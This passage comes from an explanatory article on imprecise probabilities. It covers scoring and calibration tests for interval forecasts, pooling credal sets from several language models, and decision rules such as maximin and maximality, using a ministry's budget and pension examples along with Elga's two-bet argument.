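|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.127 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.058 |

The credal set had the highest loss of the three in all but the last row. But it almost never underestimated the losses, while the single-number forecasts often did.

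In this experiment, the set represents real differences between states. A credal set for a vote in 2036 mostly represents ignorance, and Fröhlich and Williamson's score isn't designed for that. If the data come from one unknown probability, their score favours a forecast of exactly that probability. They suspect that earlier attempts failed because people assumed a single true probability behind the data but wanted a score that would reward ignorance.

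### A random draw after the report

Singh and colleagues want a scoring rule that covers ignorance as well, and they don't want to assume that every user is cautious. In their scheme, the forecaster reports a credal set, and the decision-maker uses some rule to choose an action, then pays the forecaster a share of the benefit.

If the decision-maker announces in advance one fixed rule for turning the credal set into a single probability, the forecaster doesn't need to report the set. For instance, if the rule is to use the midpoint, "0.5 to 0.7" and "exactly 0.6" always earn the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that this sort of problem affects any fixed rule that respects the preferences shared by every member of the set. They therefore have the decision-maker announce a probability distribution over rules, each defined by a set of weights, and draw one only after she receives the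 report. They prove that an honest report then has a strictly better expected score than any other if the distribution covers all possible weights and each single probability has a unique best action.

In the budget example, the overseer could draw a number λ at random between 0 and 1, take the point that fraction of the way from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, and give that point its Brier score. Suppose the forecaster's honest interval is 0.5 to 0.7. If λ is 0.25, she has to judge her prospects with a probability of 0.55, a quarter of the way through her own interval. Let *d*₁ be the amount by which she misreports the lower end and *d*₂ the amount for the upper end. Averaged over all draws, misreporting adds

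(*d*₁² + *d*₁*d*₂ + *d*₂²)/3

to her expected penalty. This is zero only if she reports both ends honestly.

| Report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.237 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.240 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.300 |

Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a true interval of 0.4 to 0.6. Only the random draw made the honest report the unique best one. When they fixed the midpoint rule in advance, reporting "exactly 0.5" did as well as the honest report, and with a worst-case rule several other intervals matched it.

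The scheme works because the forecaster also uses the draw to set her own probability. She has to act as if it were 0.5 when λ is 0 and 0.7 when λ is 1, though the draw is not evidence about parliament. Someone who judges reports by the worst case over her whole set won't do this. She will report "exactly 0.5" because its expected penalty is 0.250 whatever the true probability is, while the honest interval's could be 0.263. Someone who always uses the midpoint of her set will report "exactly 0.6". Both have the same credal set as the honest forecaster, and neither has miscalculated.

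The forecaster also needs to know the distribution of λ and how the overseer will calculate her payment, and she has to trust the overseer to draw as announced. The decision must also be finely graded. A ministry that only chooses between a plan and no plan will treat 0.2 and 0.6 alike, so paying the forecaster based on its costs can't reward her for distinguishing them. Paying by the Brier score avoids this problem and spares the minister from basing a real decision on a random draw.

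### What happens if we train a model on these scores

An ordinary proper scoring rule gives a language model no incentive to report a set of probabilities. Suppose its training data contain questions it can't tell apart, and 60 per cent of the events happen. A forecast of 0.6 gets the best average Brier score, whether there are ten such questions or ten thousand. If the developers let the model answer with an interval but score only the midpoint, "0.5 to 0.7" and "0.2 to 1" earn the same reward, so the width is arbitrary.

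Scoring the interval by a random draw would make this worse. Training moves the model towards whatever earns the best average reward on actual outcomes, which the draw doesn't affect. On these questions, the average penalty is 0.243 for "0.5 to 0.7" and 0.240 for "exactly 0.6", so training would narrow the interval to a point. Singh and colleagues' theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes a forecaster who already has a credal set and lets the draw determine her opinion.

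To preserve the set during training, developers would need an objective that responds to differences between groups of questions, as Fröhlich and Williamson's calibration test does. Nobody appears to have trained a language model on a score for credal sets. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications for future work, and Fröhlich and Williamson's experiments used only simple statistical models. An overseer could describe the random draw in her prompt, but we don't know whether a model would then reason as the theorem requires.

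### What many forecasts can show

Over many forecasts, the overseer can test whether the bounds hold. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls lower and upper probabilities calibrated on a set of events if the number that happen is at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. Suppose a model has made 1,000 forecasts:

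| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Range for the number of events | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 400 | 80 to 160 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 150 to 210 | 240 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 240 to 270 | 250 |
| All | 1,000 | 470 to 640 | 550 |

The forecasts pass as a whole, but the first two groups fail, in opposite directions. The model's moderate forecasts aren't extreme enough.

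The overseer should allow for chance. If each of the 300 events forecast in the second group had an independent probability of 0.7, the number that occurred would have a standard deviation of about 8. The 240 that did occur are 30 more than the 210 expected at the upper limit, which is too many to be luck. With 30 forecasts and 24 occurrences, the excess would be only 3 and the standard deviation 2.5, so the result would prove little.

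Höltgen recommends calibrating forecasts on groups of events with equal stakes, because the forecasts then predict the total gain or loss. If bounds of 0.5 to 0.7 on the chance of passing are calibrated for 300 votes, and each failed vote costs 10 million euros, the total cost will be between 900 million and 1.5 billion euros.

Vacuous forecasts always pass this test too, so the average width matters here as well. But the overseer shouldn't simply prefer the narrowest intervals that pass for all the events together. In the next example, the model can't tell in advance whether a year will be calm or see a political crisis:

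| | Calm years | Crisis years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget votes | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Budgets passed | 105 | 75 | 180 |
| Predicted by "exactly 0.6" | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Predicted by "0.5 to 0.7" | 75 to 105 | 75 to 105 | 150 to 210 |

The forecast of 0.6 is exactly right over all years, but in each type of year it is off by 15 budgets, or about two and a half standard deviations. The interval holds in both types. An interval can therefore fit the outcomes better than a single number if the frequency of the event varies in a way the forecaster couldn't foresee. A forecaster who could foresee it should have reported 0.7 for calm years and 0.5 for crisis years, which would have improved the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.23.

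The overseer has to choose the groups before she sees the results. Otherwise she could put all the budgets that passed into one group, and every forecast with an upper probability below 1 would fail. Grouping by year, country or topic is reasonable.

She can score the model's best single estimates with the Brier score and use these group tests for its bounds. A model whose estimates score well may still fail the group tests, as the forecast of 0.6 did. For 2036, she would have to run the tests on similar questions with earlier dates. Even if the bounds held on those, they could be too narrow for 2036, because the event's frequency has more time to change.

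## Combining credal sets from several models or experts

An overseer who consults several forecasters may find that each has a good record but that their intervals conflict. Suppose three models give these bounds and best estimates for the chance that the budget passes:

| Model | Lower | Upper | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

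B's interval overlaps with both of the others, but A and C have no probability in common.

### What each method assumes

The overseer can combine the intervals in several ways. In this table, an interval is "right" if it contains the probability the evidence supports.

| Method | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | empty | All three intervals are right |
| Values that at least two models allow | 0.45 to 0.60, or 0.65 to 0.70 | At least two are right |
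| Convex hull | 0.40 to 0.80 | At least one is right |
| Average of the bounds | 0.50 to 0.70 | The models are equally informative |
| Weighted average, half the weight on A | 0.48 to 0.68 | A is worth as much as B and C together |

Intersection assumes the most and gives the narrowest results. For A and B alone it gives 0.45 to 0.60, which is narrower than either interval. The intersection of all three is empty, which means that A or C must be wrong.

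The *convex hull* is the smallest convex set that contains all the opinions. For a single event, it runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. Averaging the bounds relies on the models' errors cancelling out, and it can exclude the right answer even if one model's interval contains it. For example, if the evidence supports 0.75, that value is inside C's interval but outside the averaged one.

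With more than two outcomes, the overseer has to combine the sets of distributions, because comparing intervals one outcome at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose one model assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to passage in February, another assigns at least 0.4 to passage in March, and a third assigns at least 0.2 to no passage, and none of them sets any other bounds. Their intervals overlap for each outcome, but the three minimums add up to 1.1, so the intersection of the sets is empty.

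### Why no average keeps everything

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana, 2018) reviews results on which properties a good pooling rule should have when opinions are point probabilities. The most common rule is *linear pooling*, a weighted average of the probabilities. If there are at least three mutually exclusive outcomes, it is the only rule that makes the pooled probability of an event depend solely on the probability each person gives that event.

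But with linear pooling, the result depends on whether forecasters average their probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters put the probability that the budget will pass at 0.2 and 0.8, and then news arrives that is four times as likely if the budget will pass as if it won't. If they average first, they get 0.5, which the news raises to 0.8. If they update first, they get 0.5 and 0.94, which average 0.72.

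*Geometric pooling* solves this problem. It multiplies the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, takes a root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example it gives 0.8 in either order. However, its answer can depend on how finely we divide the outcomes:

| | February | March | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second forecaster | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
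| Geometric pool | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Both forecasters give passage a probability of 0.5, but the pool gives it 0.44. If the forecasters had considered only "passes" and "does not pass", the pool would have given 0.5.

Averages can also destroy a shared judgement that two events are independent. Elkin and Wheeler (2018), in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, give the example of two meteorologists who disagree about tomorrow's rain and about a biased coin, but agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather:

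| | Rain | Heads | Rain and heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist One | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Meteorologist Two | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.205 |

For each meteorologist, the last number is the product of the other two, but the average of the last numbers is 0.205, while the product of the other two averages is 0.19. Someone who adopts the averages must therefore raise her probability of rain from 0.475 to 0.51 if the coin lands heads. Elkin and Wheeler find it absurd that she would pay to learn the result of a coin toss in order to forecast the weather. They also construct bets that she considers fair but that lose money on average if the events are independent. This is weaker than a Dutch book, which can't be made against her because the averages are coherent.

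The averaged opinion is less absurd if the overseer thinks that one meteorologist has the right probabilities but doesn't know which. Two considers heads three times as likely as the other meteorologist does, so seeing heads should raise her confidence in Two from 1/2 to 3/4. Her probability of rain then becomes 1/4 × 0.40 + 3/4 × 0.55, or 0.51, as the average implies. Elkin and Wheeler accept that discovering a disagreement can make one event relevant to another, and they apply their principle only where nobody changes her mind about whether the events are relevant to each other. The objection therefore has force if the overseer is sure that the coin reveals nothing about the rain or the forecasters.

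### What a set keeps

A group can avoid these conflicts by reporting a set of distributions. It can keep the forecasters' opinions as they are, or take their convex hull, which adds every possible weighted average. In this table, "no" means that the property can fail:

| Property | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Convex hull | Opinions left unmixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unanimous opinion survives | yes | yes | yes | yes |
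| The result for an event depends only on forecasts of that event | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Updating before or after pooling gives the same result | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Learning something that everyone considers irrelevant changes nothing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Events that everyone considers independent are independent in every member | no | no | no | yes |

In the updating example, the hull runs from 0.2 to 0.8 before the news and from 0.5 to 0.94 afterwards, whether pooling or updating comes first. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, extend this result to several other kinds of updating.

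The hull of the meteorologists' opinions includes their average, so rain and heads are dependent in some of its members. But the interval for rain is 0.40 to 0.55 both before and after the coin lands heads. Isaac Levi defended including the averages, arguing that a group that suspends judgement should keep every potential compromise open. Elkin and Wheeler would allow the hull but not require it.

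A disadvantage of pooling into a set is that a forecaster with private information gets no extra weight. If only Model C has read an article reporting that the coalition has settled its dispute, C's forecast is still just one opinion among three in the hull. Stewart and Ojea Quintana think this is correct, because they want the pool to represent common ground, and C's news isn't common ground yet. An overseer who wants the best forecast should give the article to all three models and ask them again.

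The greater drawback is that the combined set can be too wide. Nau (1999) objects in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* that a union of opinions can only grow as experts join and an intersection can only shrink, though a larger panel should be able to inform us better. Neither method can give more weight to a better expert. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that more people usually have less common ground, and that a group should narrow its opinion by collecting evidence. This is a good answer for a committee looking for a neutral starting point, but it doesn't help an overseer who asked more models to learn more about the vote.

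Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give a reason to choose a forecast inside the hull even if the group needs a single one. For any coherent forecast outside the hull, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. The geometric pool in the table of months is an example, because both forecasters expect the plain average (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) to get a better Brier score. The result doesn't determine which forecast inside the hull to choose.

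### Weighting bounds by how much an expert would stake

Nau's own method lets experts say how confident they are in their bounds. Each has a limited stake and states the share *c* of it that she would risk at each bound. She can risk all of it on a wide interval and less on a narrower one. Now imagine a bettor whose own probability for the budget passing is *x*. Per unit of an expert's stake, he expects to win

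*c*(1 − *x*/*L*) if *x* is below her lower bound *L*, and

*c*(*x* − *U*)/(1 − *U*) if *x* is above her upper bound *U*.

The bettor doesn't bet against an expert when *x* lies between that expert's bounds. His total expected gain is the average of his expected gains against the experts, weighted by their stakes. The group best supports the value of *x* that minimizes this gain.

Suppose the three models have equal stakes, all of which can be bet at their bounds. At *x* = 0.60, the bettor expects to win only from C, and his average gain is a third of 1 − 0.60/0.65, or 0.026. Every other value of *x* gives a larger average gain. Because even the smallest is above zero, the models are jointly incoherent, and he could guarantee a profit of 2.6 per cent of their combined stakes.

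The overseer gets an interval by allowing a somewhat larger gain. A limit of 0.05 on the gain gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.66, and a limit of 0.10 gives 0.46 to 0.71. The method therefore works even when the intersection is empty. It also preserves unanimous opinions and agrees with later updating. But language models have no money to risk, so the overseer would have to choose both the limit and the stakes, and could base the stakes on the models' records.

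Nau also considers letting the experts bet against each other until their prices meet. The resulting market price depends on their risk tolerance as well as their beliefs. In his example, the experts start with intervals of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, the second can tolerate twice as much risk as the first, and they settle on 0.365. If their tolerances were swapped, the price would be about 0.33, even with the same beliefs.

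### Copies and outliers

The overseer may not know that two of her forecasters are really the same model under different names. The next table adds either an exact copy of C or an extreme model that gives the budget 0.01 to 0.05:

| Method | Three models | With a copy of C | With the extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | empty | empty | empty |
| At least two models | 0.45–0.60 or 0.65–0.70 | 0.45–0.60 or 0.65–0.80 | 0.45–0.60 or 0.65–0.70 |
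| Convex hull | 0.40–0.80 | 0.40–0.80 | 0.01–0.80 |
| Average of the bounds | 0.50–0.70 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.38–0.54 |
| Weighted average | 0.48–0.68 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Best-supported value, equal stakes | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The copy doesn't change the weighted average only because the overseer recognised it and split C's weight between C and the copy. She gave the extreme model a weight of 10 per cent.

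An exact copy of C doesn't change the hull or the intersection, but it moves the average towards C. It also undermines the rule that requires two models, because C and its copy always agree. But one extreme model makes the hull so wide that it is nearly useless. Elkin and Pettigrew note that an expert who knows the group will use the hull could widen it deliberately by submitting an extreme forecast. They consider how to weight the opinions in a set to be an open problem.

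Real models are rarely exact copies, but their errors overlap. If *k* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as good as that of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models. By this formula they are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.77, or 1.3. (The paper gives 1.3 for the three.) *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise finds that errors shared by language models set a floor that additional models can't remove.

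Some of this correlation may be harmless. If an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, two forecasters who both give 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, even if they work independently. By contrast, two models that misread the same old article share a fault. The overseer can look for such faults by comparing the models' reasoning, and should treat versions of the same model as one source unless their records show otherwise.

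### Do averages of language models forecast better?

Averaging the best estimates discards the spread but usually improves accuracy. If the forecasts are *pᵢ*, their average is *m* and the outcome is *y*, then

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)².

The average estimate of A, B and C is 0.60. If the budget passes, its penalty is 0.160, while the three models' penalties average 0.167. If the budget fails, the figures are 0.360 and 0.367. In both cases the average forecast does better than a model picked at random would on average, but it can do worse than the best model. If the budget passes, for example, C's penalty is only 0.09.

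In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested combined forecasts from 1,121 pairs of language models on questions from ForecastBench. A plain average scored at least as well as the better model in 66 per cent of pairs. With weights learned from other questions, the combined forecast did so in 96 per cent. The comparison may overstate the advantage of learned weights, because the researchers split the data at random and could have put parts of the same question in both the training and test sets. Using three, four or five models instead of two helped little.

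Averaging models' forecasts can also give poor results. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gave 15 models without web access questions from the forecasting site Manifold. On 94 questions settled after the models' training, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. Using learned weights lowered the score to 0.241. The weights favoured models whose errors differed from the others' rather than the most accurate models, and nine of the fifteen were negative.

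Douven concludes that the benefit comes from combining different patterns of error. Part of the benefit may come from more cautious forecasts. One formula that used only two models scored 0.243, but its probabilities always fall between 0.27 and 0.73. On these questions, staying near 50 per cent was enough to beat the plain average.

Choosing different kinds of models may be more useful than adding similar ones. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general models made closely correlated forecasts, and that the best set of five forecasts came from four models. Different information may also help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving each agent its own part of the evidence prevents herding.

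### Does disagreement predict error?

Disagreement between models is a useful warning only if forecasts are worse when it is large. The evidence for this is mixed, and much of it comes from tasks other than forecasting. *Wrong Together* (2026) used six language models to simulate people's answers to questions. Disagreement between the models predicted which estimates were wrong, scoring 0.71 for absolute levels and 0.87 for differences between levels, where guessing would score 0.5. The score for levels is probably lower because a bias shared by all the models causes errors in the levels without causing disagreement, whereas it cancels out when one level is subtracted from another. For five of the six models, the spread of a single model's repeated answers predicted errors in the differences much less well than disagreement between models did.

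On forecasting questions, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that the variance of several sampled forecasts tracked the Brier score better than stated confidence did, though it distinguished poorly among the more uncertain questions. However, when models from seven providers rated company calls, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that disagreement among the models was not followed by larger errors in analysts' forecasts or by more disagreement among analysts.

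Agreement can also hide uncertainty about events that would affect every forecast. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) recommends testing whether the spread of forecasts predicts error better than ordinary, observable risk does. For yes-or-no questions, the average forecast already indicates much of that risk, because even well-calibrated forecasts score worse near 0.5, where models can also disagree more. The overseer should therefore compare past questions with similar averages and check whether forecasts scored worse when the spread was wide.

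### When to report the average, the spread or both

If the average has a good record on similar questions and the spread hasn't predicted errors, the overseer can report the average alone. If errors have been larger when the spread was wide, or if she has no comparable record, she should report both. For the budget she could write: "The average estimate is 0.60. The three models' intervals together run from 0.40 to 0.80." She should also say which models share a developer or news source, so that the minister doesn't mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

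Reporting the spread without an average is better if the models assume incompatible facts. Suppose A assumes that the coalition has split, C assumes that it has not, and the overseer can't say which is more likely. The average of 0.60 then depends on how many models happened to make each assumption. She can tell the minister more by reporting two ranges, 0.40 to 0.60 if the coalition has split and 0.65 to 0.80 if it has not.

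## Deciding and advising with a credal set

A minister who receives a range of probabilities still has to choose one action. If she had a single probability, she could calculate each option's expected gain and pick the option with the largest. With a credal set, the option with the largest expected gain may depend on which probability in the set she uses.

Suppose the ministry has built a new system for paying pensions. It can launch the system nationally, run a pilot in one region, or delay. Given the evidence, the probability of a fault that would cause serious harm is between 0.05 and 0.30. The table shows the possible results in millions of euros and the expected gain at both ends of the interval and at its midpoint.

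| Option | No harm | Harm | Expected at 0.05 | Expected at 0.30 | Expected at 0.175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10 | −50 | 7.0 | −8.0 | −0.5 |
| Pilot | 4 | −12 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability of harm, launching is worth 10 − 60*p* on average and the pilot 4 − 16*p*. Launching is therefore best if *p* is below 0.136, the pilot is best between 0.136 and 0.25, and delay is best above 0.25. The interval includes values in all three ranges.

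### What each rule chooses

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main decision rules for credal sets. The table applies four of them to the launch, along with the Hurwicz criterion and the midpoint. "Worst" and "best" are an option's lowest and highest expected gains across the set, so the worst figure for launching is −8, not −50.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
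|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Picks the option with the highest worst expected gain | Delay |
| Hurwicz | Gives weight α to the best expected gain and 1 − α to the worst | Delay if α is below 0.20, pilot from 0.20 to 0.65, launch above 0.65 |
| Midpoint | Treats the probability as 0.175 | Pilot |
| E-admissibility | Keeps each option that is best under some member | All three |
| Maximality | Drops an option only if one other option is better under every member | All three |
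| Interval dominance | Drops an option only if another's worst expected gain is above its best | All three |

Under *maximin*, the decision-maker should prepare for the least favourable member of the set. One argument for it uses the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue makes both choices best, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires the opposite. Maximin recommends both, because the lower probability of red exceeds that of blue, and the lower probability of "not red" exceeds that of "not blue".

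In the launch example, however, maximin rejects the pilot because its expected loss could be 0.8 million, even though its expected gain could be 3.2 million. The Hurwicz rule weighs both, but the evidence doesn't determine α. Since launching and the pilot both get worse as harm becomes more likely, choosing α amounts to choosing a single probability of harm, 0.30 − 0.25α. An official who picks α after seeing the interval can justify any of the three options.

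Anyone who uses the midpoint assumes that the middle of the interval is special. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it can't support an exact price for a bet either. Midpoints can also bring back incoherence. The budget's intervals of 0.30 to 0.40 for February, 0.20 to 0.30 for March and 0.40 to 0.50 for not passing are coherent, but their midpoints add up to 1.05.

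### Where the permissive rules differ

E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can all leave several options open. They give the same answer for the launch, but their answers differ when two more options are added. The first is a small pilot, which gains 2 million if there is no harm and loses 7 million if there is. The second is a pilot with extra staff, which gains 3 million or loses 11 million in the same two cases.

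| Option | Expected at 0.05 | Expected at 0.30 | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | 1.55 | −0.70 | drops | keeps | keeps |
| Pilot with extra staff | 2.30 | −1.20 | drops | drops | keeps |

Maximality drops the pilot with extra staff because the ordinary pilot is better at every probability in the interval. Interval dominance keeps it because that rule compares only the ends of the ranges, and the pilot's best figure, 2.30, is above the worst figure for every other option.

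The small pilot is never the best option. The ordinary pilot beats it if *p* is below 0.286, and delay beats it if *p* is above 0.222. But neither beats it over the whole interval, so maximality keeps it. This is hard to defend, because the ministry could toss a fair coin between the ordinary pilot and delay. On average, it would then gain 2 million if there is no harm and lose only 6 million if there is. Troffaes uses a similar mixture to argue for E-admissibility, which never keeps an option that such a mixture beats.

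Every E-admissible option is also maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Maximin's choice is always maximal, though it may not be best under any member of the set. When there are two options, E-admissibility and maximality select the same ones. Interval dominance is the easiest to calculate, so an overseer with a long list of options can use it first and then apply E-admissibility to those that remain.

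### Who should settle the remainder

The three options left by a permissive rule are not necessarily equally good. A slightly cheaper launch wouldn't settle the choice, just as an extra cent on a coin ticket wouldn't. DiGiovanni, who defends maximality, suggests choosing among the remaining options for reasons other than their total consequences. For the pension system, the ministry might give priority to people who would go hungry if a payment failed, and rule out a national launch for that reason.

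The language model shouldn't make this choice without telling the overseer. If she asks it only for a recommendation, it may answer "run the pilot" without mentioning that the evidence also allows a launch. A differently worded question might produce a different recommendation from the same evidence. She should have the model list every option the evidence allows, with the probabilities at which each is best.

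When the credal set leaves more than one option open, a fixed policy is the best way to settle routine decisions. For example, the ministry could require a pilot whenever the credal set rules out neither a pilot nor a national launch. It should write the policy before anyone knows the interval, so that nobody can choose the rule to get the result they want. Unusual or irreversible decisions should go to the overseer, or to the minister if they involve a choice between public goals.

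### When the interval crosses a threshold

The width of an interval matters to a decision only if it changes which option is best. If better evidence narrowed the probability of harm to between 0.05 and 0.12, the ministry should launch, and further argument about the exact figure would not change that. The original interval contains both thresholds, 0.136 and 0.25, so more evidence could help the ministry choose.

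According to the EA Forum's *Value of information*, how much she should pay for the evidence depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. Suppose the ministry will run the pilot unless it learns more. Launching would be worth 3.8 million more than the pilot at a probability of 0.05, and delay would be worth 0.8 million more than the pilot at 0.30. A study that only settled which probability to use would therefore be worth at most 3.8 million. An inspection certain to reveal any fault would be worth more, because the ministry could then launch a sound system and hold back a faulty one. The average improvement over the pilot would be 6.3 million at a probability of 0.05 and 7.8 million at 0.30. The payoffs don't include the value of any evidence the pilot itself would produce.

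Some research reduces uncertainty without helping with the decision. Suppose the fault could be in the software, which engineers can test, or in old pension records, which nobody can check in time. If testing the software would only narrow the interval to 0.08–0.27, all three options would still be open. DiGiovanni makes the same point about researching the tractable part of a problem when the intractable part alone would leave the answer indeterminate.

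Delay makes sense when useful evidence will arrive soon and waiting does little harm. Human review makes sense when no evidence that is practical to gather would move the interval to one side of the threshold, or when a mistake would be irreversible. It is also worthwhile when an endpoint lies close to a threshold, since the endpoints are approximate. The reviewer should see the reasons for the interval as well as the numbers, because with the numbers alone she can only repeat the calculation.

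### Elga's two bets

Permissive rules run into trouble when decisions come one after another. Elga imagines someone who learns in advance that she will be offered two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". She has to answer the offer of bet A before she gets the offer of bet B, and nothing happens in between to change her opinion about H. The payoffs are in dollars:

| | H is true | H is false |
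|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

Suppose her probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80. Bet A then has an expected gain between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule lets her refuse each bet. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, although accepting both would have earned $5 for certain.

A person with a precise probability never rejects both bets. She finds bet A attractive if her probability is below 0.6 and bet B attractive if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person must have precise probabilities.

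He considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to say that refusing bet A narrows her interval to 0.60 to 0.80, which makes bet B attractive. But then putting on a raincoat would itself have to make someone more confident of rain.

A better reply is that when she refuses bet A, she also plans to accept bet B, and then keeps to the plan. Another reply is that the sequence of two refusals can be irrational even if each refusal is acceptable alone. Elga objects to both replies by comparing someone who has just refused bet A with someone who was never offered it. Both now face bet B with the same opinion and the same possible payoffs, and both care only about money, so it is unclear why only one of them should have to accept. Some philosophers answer that keeping to a good plan is rational because people who do so get better results over time.

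Elga's objection is strong against an ideal person who cares only about future payoffs. It is weaker against a ministry, which has reasons to honour a plan that other people rely on. A ministry can also treat the two bets as one decision. Taking both then pays 5 whatever happens, while taking neither pays 0. The midpoint rule therefore rejects "neither", and so do the other rules in the earlier table once the clearly inferior options are removed.

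Maximin escapes the argument in another way, if the person looks ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the steps:

| After bet A | Worst expected gain if she accepts B | Worst expected gain if she refuses B | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | −5 | Accept B |
| Refused | −7.50 | 0 | Refuse B |

She can therefore foresee that she will gain 5 dollars for certain if she accepts bet A and nothing if she refuses it, so she accepts. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his criticism. A similar argument can be made for the Hurwicz rule, but not for permissive rules, because she can't use them to predict what she will do about bet B.

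Mahtani doubts that this reply works even for maximin. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable ways, so they can't count on their own later choices. The same worry applies to a language model that handles the two offers in separate conversations. The model may not know that it has already refused bet A, and its next answer may depend on how the offer is worded.

Other critics question whether refusing both bets is irrational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga gives no independent argument that it is, and shows that at least one imprecise rule satisfies a slightly weaker requirement. The most permissive rules fail the weaker requirement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an argument like Elga's would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

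The argument shows a real drawback of applying a permissive rule to one decision at a time, but it doesn't refute imprecise opinions. The overseer can largely avoid this drawback by keeping a record of the model's recommendations and reviewing related decisions together.

### Paying to avoid free information

Looking ahead solves maximin's problem with Elga's bets but causes a different one. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a marble will come from. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

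Before the overseer learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet's expected value is 1. If she learns that the coin selected X, her probability of black dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, because X might contain any number of black marbles. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3, so under maximin she should refuse it. The same happens if she learns that the coin selected Y.

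She can work out in advance that she will refuse the bet and get 0 if she accepts the information, but will take a bet worth 1 if she avoids it. Maximin therefore requires her to pay any fee below 1 to avoid free information.

She would not do this if she used any single member of her credal set for both this choice and the later one. Using a member that gives probability 1 to all the black marbles being in X, she would bet on X and refuse to bet on Y, for an average gain of 1.50. But different members favor different urns, so under maximin she refuses both times.

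Under maximality, she may either bet or refuse after she learns which urn it is, so she can't predict that she will refuse. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality may permit her to pay to avoid free information but never requires her to, and they prefer maximality to maximin for that reason.

A fixed policy for settling the remaining choices can bring the problem back. If the policy is to refuse when in doubt, she can again predict that she will refuse the bet, so it seems worth paying to avoid the information. She can prevent this by committing to a whole plan before she gets the information, such as taking the bet whichever urn it is. That plan has an expected value of 1 under every member of the set, so the information does no harm.

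For oversight, a rule that can require someone to avoid evidence is worse than one that leaves too many options open. If a cautious adviser recommends cancelling a free safety audit, the overseer should check whether the adviser's decision rule is the reason.

### What to tell the minister

If the same option is best across the whole interval, the minister mainly needs the recommendation, with the interval in support. If the interval crosses a threshold, she also needs to know what would change the advice. For the pension system, the overseer could write:

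> The evidence supports a probability of serious harm between 5 and 30 per cent. Our best estimate is 12 per cent, based on similar systems. The range is wide mainly because nobody has checked the old pension records. Launching is best if the probability is below about 14 per cent, a pilot is best from there to 25 per cent, and delay is best above that.

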